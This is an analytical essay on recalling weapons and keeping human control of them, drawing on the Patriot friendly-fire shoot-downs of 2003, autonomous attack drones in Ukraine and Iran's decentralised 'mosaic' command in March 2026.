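After the loss of the Tornado, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody switched it back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

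On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was protecting were targets. Each report made the other units more confident. But Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If both batteries were seeing the effects of this interference, the second report wasn't independent evidence.

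The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, but its seeker found White's aircraft.

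US Central Command's summary suggests that the launch was less accidental. The Washington Post took the summary to mean that the command centre had ordered two missiles fired. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" because its staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. "Launch status" fits Hawley's version, but the stated reason suggests that the staff meant to fire.

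An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

### Why crews trusted the computer

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the thirty days of fighting, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriots mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those were two of the eleven engagements by US Patriots, or 18%. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, errors that are very rare per sortie can still make up a large share of the system's engagements.

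The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment, which found that the crews had done what the Army taught them. Tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify targets, but Hawley found that training didn't cover this. Crews practised set routines, which an Army board dismissed as "rote drills", and had little practice in questioning what the screen showed. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

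Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is at the controls. A supervisor who always accepts the computer's recommendation will never stop a bad shot. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, therefore use the term "positive human control" only for firing decisions that a person has consciously thought through.

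Good training helps crews supervise an automated weapon, but people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the crew has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the IFF problems left them so little time and information to overrule the computer. He puts more blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software, since they tested whether soldiers could cope with it only when the design was almost finished. Whether a better-trained crew could have saved the Tornado depends partly on how long the Patriot crew really had. With a minute, a crew in the habit of questioning odd tracks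 could have waited for the flight path to change. If they had less than ten seconds, better training would probably not have helped, and only better software or a different rule could have saved the aircraft.

### Would a working link have prevented the losses?

A working link might well have saved the Tornado, mainly by giving the Patriot crew better information before the emergency began. The RAF board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Battalion headquarters could also have passed on the Mode 1 codes more easily, but the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and the suspected power failure may have disabled that too.

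It is much less likely that headquarters could have used the link to call off the shot. Somebody there would have had to see that the battery was about to fire, realise that the target was a Tornado and get an order through, all within a minute. Doing this in ten seconds would have been practically impossible.

Narrower classification criteria could also have saved the Tornado, even if the battery had no data link. So could a different lost-contact default, under which a battery without its own link had to hold fire against anti-radiation missiles unless headquarters confirmed the target. That default would have exposed the crew to a real missile, so it would make sense only where that threat was low. Iraq in 2003 may have been such a place, since the RAF board thought the criteria were much broader than the Iraqi threat justified.

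In the F/A-18 case, the link worked. The first battery used it to report a missile that didn't exist, and the command centre used it to send the order that led to the launch. An operator could also have recalled the weapon by aborting the interceptor in flight, but the people able to do so believed they were shooting at a missile. A faster abort command wouldn't have helped unless somebody had told them that the target wasn't a missile.

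That information would probably have had to come from outside the Patriot units, for example from a radar aircraft or a Navy ship that was tracking White. The Defense Science Board found that the armed forces were a long way from sharing and matching tracks this way. It wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", with battalion headquarters as its closest connection.

### What changed afterwards

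After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed Air Force permission for each engagement. This was stricter than "weapons hold", which allows self-defence. The recall of authority worked, and no Patriot fired again during the invasion. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

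The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes as a replacement for keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, the system can't fire until an operator explicitly consents, so readying a launcher no longer amounts to firing it. This would probably have saved White if Hawley is right about what the tactical director intended, but if the staff already meant to fire, they would presumably have consented.

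The Army also tried a larger coordination centre at battalion level, after accepting that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. It added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to check the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested updated software in 2006, Hawley and his colleagues still saw friendly-fire errors much like those in Iraq. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors continued in tests, especially when crews faced something they hadn't trained for.

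The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system be checked after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

### The case for local authority and automation

The Air Force's restriction could have led to deaths if Iraq had kept firing ballistic missiles, because crews often have too little time to ask permission before intercepting one. Hawley thought the restriction in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", and considered it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

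Before that, the Patriots had done very well at their main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The task was harder because the Iraqi missiles had a short range and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads. A single missile landing on a crowded base could have killed far more people than the two mistaken shoot-downs did.

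Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation when many missiles arrive at once, because people approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Local authority also lets batteries keep firing if an enemy jams their link to headquarters.

These are good reasons to let batteries fire at ballistic missiles without asking permission, but they are weaker support for the rule that led to the loss of the Tornado, because that rule applied very broad criteria to a threat that Iraq may hardly have posed. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles wouldn't have been enough to protect friendly aircraft, though, since the computer had labelled White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

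A better approach would be to use automatic fire when a heavy missile attack is likely and friendly aircraft are few or kept to known corridors, and to require explicit consent when many friendly aircraft are flying. Higher command could switch batteries between the two modes as conditions changed, but a battery that lost contact would stay in its last mode unless its standing orders required a change.

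## Attack drones in Ukraine that work without a radio link

Some attack drones in Ukraine have no receiver, so nobody can stop them after launch, whereas Patriot crews could abort a missile in flight. Russia and Ukraine both turned to onboard autonomy because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones. On most drones, the software only completes an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but both countries have reportedly sent out drones that choose targets themselves.

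### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target by watching video from an onboard camera. A jammer that drowns out either the pilot's commands or the video signal can ruin the attack. The signals also fade when the drone drops behind trees or buildings, which tends to happen just before it hits. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports, based on dozens of CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that onboard guidance raised the share of FPV drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. As a result, a unit that had needed eight or nine drones for a target often needed only one or two.

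Autonomy also protects pilots, whose transmissions can give away their position. If a drone needs no control signal, its crew can leave as soon as it has launched. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

Armies have other ways to get around jamming. Mesh networks relay signals from one drone to the next. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries commands and video, and radio jammers cannot affect it. The cable lets the pilot call off the attack up to impact, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, while Ukraine pushed ahead with onboard AI.

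For a while the cable was also more reliable than automatic targeting. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. By September 2026 Ukraine was holding an official trial in which drones had to lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away. Six of the seven companies that entered passed.

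According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy, jamming a drone's radio link becomes pointless once the drone navigates and makes every attack decision on board.

### From remote piloting to independent target selection

A pilot who gets a stop order can turn a remotely piloted drone away until just before impact, and losing the link usually ends the attack.

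Terminal guidance automates the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. The onboard computer then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. Because a person has picked the target, a drone used this way isn't an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

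A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. According to CSIS, Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions at any time, but that can only be true while the drone is still receiving commands. If the link drops just after the pilot marks a truck, nobody can call off the attack when the truck turns out to be an ambulance. A delay of 18 seconds hardly matters for a ceasefire, but the time out of the pilot's control may grow. CSIS found that the range of automatic target recognition had risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that locked on from two kilometres and immediately lost the link would be out of its pilot's control for over a minute.

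One specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target on its own if contact has failed. Higher command can recall the drone during the approach but not after the link is lost, and the drone can keep searching until its battery runs out.

With independent target selection, the crew gives the drone an area and a type of target, and the software does the rest. The LB.ua interview divides this work into navigation, detection, identification, tracking, the decision to attack and the attack itself. Developers are improving these functions separately, so a drone can become fully autonomous gradually. A fully autonomous drone could still carry a receiver and accept a stop order, but the drones in the 2024 test and the Zaporizhzhia strike reportedly had no link, so no one could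 recall them after takeoff.

### What a drone does when the link fails

A lost-link procedure is what a drone is set to do on its own if it loses contact. PX4, a free autopilot program for small drones, lets the user choose one before a flight. The drone can hold its position, return to where it took off, land where it is, shut off its motors, or ignore the loss and carry on.

Loitering gives the pilot time to restore the link, perhaps by changing frequency, and a stop order sent in the meantime may still get through. But a small quadcopter may have only twenty or thirty minutes of battery, and circling inside a jammed area wastes it. Returning takes the drone out of the jamming and back towards an antenna that can control it. This suits surveillance drones and large reusable aircraft better than one-way attack drones, because a live warhead endangers the crew and the enemy may follow the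 drone to their position. Landing also ends the attack, but the enemy may capture a working drone, or a bomb may be left in a field.

When a cheap attack drone loses its radio link, the obvious choice is to let it fly on. Some cost as little as $400, so the crew risks little and may still hit a target.

Crews can change the setting between flights. If higher command expected a ceasefire on Friday, it could order crews on Thursday to switch the setting from continuing to landing, and accept that jamming would waste more drones for a day. Returning is harder than landing, because jammers often block satellite navigation along with the control link. But a drone that finds its way to a target by comparing the ground below with stored images could use the same equipment to fly home.

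### Shooting down one's own drone

Large drones sometimes fail to follow their lost-link procedure. On September 13, 2009, US controllers lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Reapers normally follow a programmed route when the satellite link fails, but this one stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, towards Tajikistan. A US Air Force F-15E fighter fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. As the drone came down, the controllers reportedly regained the link and flew it into a mountain.

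On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter, apparently an Su-57, shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The S-70 is an experimental jet-powered drone about as big as a fighter. Moscow gave no public explanation at the time. Most analysts concluded that Russia had lost control of the drone and shot it down to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground, and Ukrainian specialists collected it.

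Shooting down a drone is a crude form of recall, but it can work when the radio doesn't. In both cases it required knowing where the drone was and having a fighter close enough to catch it, which no air force could do for every quadcopter. Ukraine has plenty of cheap interceptor drones. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports nearly 500,000 interception missions between March and the end of September 2026. Crews could in principle use interceptors against their own stray drones, but a small drone that transmits nothing is hard to find and hard to tell from an enemy's. It would be simpler for a ceasefire agreement to let each side shoot down any drone that crosses the line after the deadline, without treating either the crossing or the interception as a deliberate violation.

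### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported what may have been the first deliberate use of fully autonomous drones to kill people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. According to dev.ua, the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then enter "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself.

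The crew couldn't watch the attack. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human-piloted drones later flew over the area, and from what their pilots saw, the Ukrainians concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

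Footage from a later flight is weak evidence about any single attack. It can show bodies and a wrecked vehicle, but not necessarily what hit them, and other weapons were in use on that part of the front. Nobody could have seen whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender. Most of the ten drones are also unaccounted for. Some may have missed, crashed or found nothing. If a ceasefire had begun during the search, higher command would not have known how many drones were still flying.

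The story depends on Kokhanovskyy's account alone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and argues that it probably won't. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomous weapons and, according to a separate Small Wars Journal article, thinks Ukraine should change its rules on them. But he was speaking at an embassy event and describing something that seems to conflict with his own government's policy, which makes it less likely that he invented it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

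Accounts of Ukraine's ban differ. Tom's Hardware describes it as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, the broader ban would rule out the terminal guidance that Ukraine's defence ministry is encouraging its units to buy, so the narrower version is more plausible.

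Ukraine has more recently tested a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. According to Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Ukraine used it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but has not put it into mass production. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, discussed the test in an interview for The New York Times. The narrower version, a ban on targeting humans, would also allow these strikes because the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, although people may well work beside them. Officials at the embassy event said the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies.

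### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone hit an apartment building near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The first official count was two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026). The following month, the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that no human pilot had guided the drone.

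The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. It flew with about five others, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which sell for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the attack was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

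The operators had therefore chosen a particular gas station in advance, loaded the drone with images of the ground along the route and given it a set of target types. They left the software to choose which object at the gas station to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

Some of this remains inference. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the original article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones, and Nvidia identified their computers from photographs. Ukrainian officials are therefore the public's only source for which computer the fatal drone carried, although the other wreckage supports their account. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but they can't show which object it had selected. The propane tanks are a reasonable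 guess based on the code and the drone's destination.

The evidence also does not suggest that the software chose to attack the people who died. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the gas station, and the victims were sheltering below the wall it hit. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have struck the same wall. If willing, a pilot with working video might have steered round it or broken off the attack after seeing people there.

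A receiver alone would probably not have saved them. Someone would also have needed live video and a reason to stop, and the operators had deliberately sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been targeting pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres with its autonomous drones. A rule against attacking gas stations used by civilians would have changed the outcome whether or not the drone had a pilot.

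An AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, the first documented case of such a drone killing civilians, according to CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar. Russia had already been using drones that choose their own targets. In May 2025, it was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a model that needed no operator's approval for the final strike, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Jamming can't stop such drones, so the people of Zaporizhzhia have turned to physical defences. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes about 240 miles of netting, and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

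### How Ukrainian brigades buy, modify and use drones

Ukrainian brigades get drones from the defence ministry and donors, and also buy their own. While he was minister, Fedorov promoted a website where soldiers order weapons for themselves, which Kramer compares to Amazon. Units also earn points for hits confirmed on video and can exchange them for more drones. Deciding what earns points gives the centre some influence over how units fight. A unit would earn nothing for a hit by a drone that sends back no video, unless another aircraft filmed the result.

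Brigades can also modify the drones they have bought. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the Lupynis drone, sells its guidance module separately, with its own camera, so that it can be fitted to another maker's drone. The company says the module costs $150 or more, or 10–20% of the cost of a drone, and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. CSIS found that soldiers need between half an hour and a day of training on autonomous systems. A unit can therefore add terminal guidance to an ordinary piloted drone without waiting for the ministry to issue a new weapon. Converting that drone to choose its own targets may then require only different software. Because both kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer, an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell which kind a brigade had.

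RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes the September 2026 trial, which the ministry's armaments directorate ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator. A drone with a payload of at least two kilograms had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the target in two of three attempts. The organisers recommended the successful products for purchase, but the military users will decide when to use the guidance on a mission.

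These conditions tested whether a drone could hit its target, but not whether the pilot could call it off after lock-on. Brave1 and the ministry could easily test this by ordering the pilot to abort one of the attempts and failing any drone that continued. They could also publish the distance at which each product stops accepting commands, so that a brigade would know when it could no longer recall the drone.

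The ministry says that a human makes the decision to use the technology. This might mean that a person picks every target, or only that a person launches a drone that will pick its own. The Defense AI Center A1, which the ministry opened in March 2026, is more explicit and describes its approach as keeping a human in the loop, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей* cites an arms industry association as saying that most systems leave the decision to fire to a commander or operator. But the ministry and Brave1 say that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, and Zelensky has warned that AI could be making battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

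Central bodies have less power over drones that a brigade already owns. The ministry can stop recommending a module or paying for it, but the brigade can keep using its stock. There is no public evidence that Kyiv can disable modules remotely, and a drone without a receiver couldn't receive such a command. In February 2026, however, SpaceX cut off service across the front to Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using without permission. Russia relied more on mesh networks afterwards. Cutting a communications service can stop drones that need a pilot, but it also gives their users another reason to want autonomous drones.

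Kyiv can find out what its brigades are doing from Mission Control, where crews record their missions. It is part of Delta, the armed forces' shared battlefield software. Crews filed about 196,000 records a month at the start of 2026 and more than 1.8 million in September. Operators also use the system to plan missions and avoid hitting their own side, so it could help higher command identify which units need a stop order. However, records filed after a strike can't show which drones are in the air now.

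The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many drones would be in the air when a ceasefire began. Crews reported over three million attack missions from March to the end of September, or about 14,000 a day. If each mission used one drone for twenty minutes, about 200 would be in the air at any moment, on average. Most of those would hit something, crash or run out of power within half an hour. Crews that hadn't received the ceasefire order would be the bigger danger, since a unit with several boxes of drones and no working radio could keep attacking for days.

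### What an army gives up without a receiver

The military case for terminal guidance is strong. It wastes fewer drones, can be used by less skilled pilots and keeps people further from the enemy, while the pilot gives up control for only a few seconds. The CSIS hit rates support this kind of autonomy, but they don't show that letting a drone choose its own target would raise hit rates by as much again.

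Terminal guidance is useless if jamming stops the pilot from getting the drone close enough to see the target. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russia's jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact from launch. A fibre-optic cable would help at short range. For a fixed target further away, such as a fuel depot, a crew could load the exact aim point in advance and let the drone navigate there by terrain images. Only a drone that finds and selects its own target can attack moving vehicles and people beyond the reach of a cable or radio, and these are the targets that a crew knows least about at launch.

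A drone without a receiver has only the constraints its crew loaded before launch. If it is looking for military trucks, the crew can't tell it that one has begun evacuating civilians or that friendly infantry have moved into the area. A specialist quoted by UNN worried that a system error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could cause a drone to endanger friendly troops or civilians. Designs that restrict a drone's permission to fire when its sensors degrade might prevent some mistaken attacks, but the crew still couldn't notify it of a ceasefire.

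Supporters reply that armies have always fired weapons they couldn't recall. Some experts told Kramer that weapons ought to have AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb can't detect what it will hit. The comparison is fair for a drone that searches one trench line for five minutes. It is less convincing for a drone that hunts across a district for an hour, since a shell lands within a minute or two, close to where the gunner aimed. Better recognition also helps civilians only if the people who choose the target types want to spare them, and the software in Zaporizhzhia had apparently learned to find propane tanks.

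Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that "it's the human that decides how to use that tool." If a drone has no receiver, the human decides only once, before launch, and must get every limit right then. An army can make this tolerable for short-range drones by giving them a small search area and a battery that soon runs out.

On longer flights, a radio that only listens could pick up a stop order wherever the jamming is weak. It adds little weight and doesn't reveal the crew's position. The gas station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front line, a flight of more than eight minutes at 100 kilometres an hour. The main drawback is that an enemy who learned or forged the stop command could bring down a whole wave of drones. Operational nuclear missiles carry no destruct command partly for this reason. Using a different code for each drone would limit the damage to one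 drone per stolen code. Managing the codes would be a nuisance for thousands of cheap quadcopters a day, but reasonable for the much smaller number of drones that can reach a city.

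## Iran's provincial commands in March 2026

On March 7, 2026, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced that the leadership had told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries. Missiles and drones continued to hit those countries that day and into the night. Six days earlier, the foreign minister had described Iran's military units as isolated and working from general instructions. Most of the weapons apparently flew to targets chosen before launch, so they were less of a recall problem than the drones in Ukraine that search for targets. Getting the commanders to stop was the harder problem, and it is disputed whether the people who controlled them wanted them to stop.

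### How mosaic defence works

Mosaic defence is a doctrine of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular army that answers directly to the supreme leader. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who ran the Guards' strategic studies centre, oversaw the first version in 2005. According to Kasra Aarabi, a researcher quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Guards had watched Iraq's army collapse in 2003 and wanted each province to be able to defend itself. Jafari became their commander in 2007 and soon reorganised them into 31 provincial commands. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) reports that each could operate in its own zone without central authorisation. Each also had its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), and could call up the Basij, a volunteer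 militia under the Guards.

Iran's planners expected an American invasion. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) describes a plan in which the regular army would meet the invader first, while the Guards and the Basij prepared ambushes in cities and attacked supply lines. A provincial commander who lost contact with Tehran during such an invasion would need little guidance, because the enemy would be nearby. This independence is riskier when an officer's weapons can reach another country. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, warned years before the war that such independence could cause unintended escalation in the Persian Gulf.

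Iran's war with Israel in June 2025 showed the danger of relying on a few senior commanders. Israel killed many of them early on, and Carvalho and Rego think the resulting confusion helped make Iran's salvos weaker and less coordinated as the war continued. But Iran seems to have stopped on time, since by their account it launched its last wave minutes before the fighting ended on June 24.

Before the next war began in February 2026, the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks, and Reuters reported that mid-ranking officers could attack neighbouring states. The deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik, said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors across three ranks. RUSI's *How Tehran's missiles can reach deep inside Europe* quotes Sidharth Kaushal, an analyst at the London think tank, as saying that under such delegation, officers who follow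 standard rules of engagement in peacetime would presume greater authority if they couldn't contact higher command.

Like Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, this arrangement authorized commanders in advance to act if they couldn't reach their superiors. Eisenhower's commanders lost that authority as soon as contact returned. Iran hasn't published its instructions, so outsiders don't know whether they included a similar limit or which countries units could attack.

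### Who controlled the long-range weapons

Specialists give good reasons to separate the 31 provincial commands from the missiles hitting the Gulf, though much of the coverage in March treated them as parts of one system. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes mosaic defence as decentralising the Guards' Ground Forces. The Guards' Aerospace Force, a separate branch, oversees the missile and drone programmes and led the attacks on Israel in April and October 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition*. The regular armed forces, with about 420,000 people, are larger than the Guards, but NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) notes that they don't control the ballistic missiles.

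However, CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank, describes the provincial commands as having their own missiles and drones. The Guards' Ground Forces have strike weapons, although an analyst quoted by the Star-Telegram ranks them below those of the Aerospace Force. Some Gulf cities are two or three hundred kilometres from Iran, so a provincial unit might have been able to hit them. The drones that hit the Omani port of Duqm on March 1 are less likely to have come from a provincial stockpile, because Duqm is more than 600 kilometres from the nearest Iranian coast.

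The Guards therefore probably delegated authority over long-range weapons within the Aerospace Force, to the officers who ran missile and drone units, rather than to the 31 provincial commanders. Command would still have been distributed. Kasapoğlu argues in *The Next 72 Hours in Iran* that missile operations require pre-delegated authority, secure communications and working logistics. But a stop order would then have had to go through the Aerospace Force's headquarters, where a single general could forward or ignore it. That headquarters may not have been working properly. On March 21, Iran International's *IRGC aerospace chief faces internal criticism over battlefield absence* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said that the force's commander, Majid Mousavi, had left his forces without leadership.

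### From the first strikes to the president's retreat

On February 28, US and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the commander of the Guards, the defence minister and the chief of staff, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* reports that Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates that day, and also targeted Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours.

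By the next morning Iran nominally had new leaders. Republic World's *Brigadier General Ahmad Vahidi Appointed New IRGC Chief* (2026) cited state-linked reports naming Ahmad Vahidi as head of the Guards. Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and the senior cleric Alireza Arafi formed a council that took over the supreme leader's duties.

On March 1, a drone hit foreign workers' housing at Duqm, Oman, and injured one person. Debris from a second fell near fuel tanks but did no damage, The Jerusalem Post reported. Oman was an odd target for Iran because it had just been mediating nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera the same day, "What happened in Oman was not our choice," and added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. According to Arab Times' *Iran's military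 units are acting independently* (2026), he called Iran's military units "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given in advance.

Araghchi also posted online that day that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end". If he was right about the isolated units, it's hard to see how Tehran could decide when they would stop.

Turkey said it intercepted an Iranian missile near its border on March 4, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport on March 5. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* notes that the head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms.

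Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours on state television on Saturday morning, March 7, and said the armed forces had "fired at will because their commanders were absent" (Armstrong and Barabas, *Iran's president apologises for air strikes on Gulf countries*). He said the council had decided on Friday that the forces should no longer attack neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. According to Harisi, in *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, Pezeshkian said the forces had already received the decision.

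The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Morning Special Report, March 7, 2026* covers attacks from about 11:30 p.m. on Friday to 4:30 p.m. on Saturday, Tehran time. It lists two drone strikes in the UAE, including one on Dubai's airport, and attacks on US bases and energy infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. Some of these attacks came before the broadcast, but nearly all came after the order if it went out on Friday. The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) reports that strikes continued into Saturday night and hit desalination plants, airports and government buildings.

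Other officials quickly contradicted the president. The armed forces' spokesman, Abolfazl Shekarchi, warned that any country that gave space to Iran's enemies would be a legitimate target (Tabnak, *Iran's Armed Forces*, 2026). Mohseni-Ejei, a member of the council that had supposedly given the order, wrote that "intense attacks" on enemy positions in the region would continue. Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, said that responding to attacks launched from neighbouring countries was "a standing policy" (Dawn, *Security chief Larijani warns of continued Iranian response to attacks*, 2026). He also insisted that the leaders had no disagreements (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, *Iran sends conflicting signals on war*, 2026).

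Pezeshkian backtracked within hours. *Iranian President's Apology Showcases Leadership Rifts* (Nikounazar and Boxerman, 2026), in The New York Times, reported a second statement saying Iran had not attacked its "friendly and neighboring countries". On Sunday he said the enemy had misinterpreted him and that Iran had to respond to attacks. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader the same day, ending the council's temporary authority two days after it reportedly gave the order.

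### Did the order fail to arrive?

Poor communications could explain some of Saturday's attacks. RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026) quotes its analyst Robert Tollast, who thought missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers because an enemy could intercept their radio messages. Under bombing, a messenger from Tehran could easily take a day to reach a launch site in the south. Aarabi thought the increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might be a sign that the command structure was beginning to degrade.

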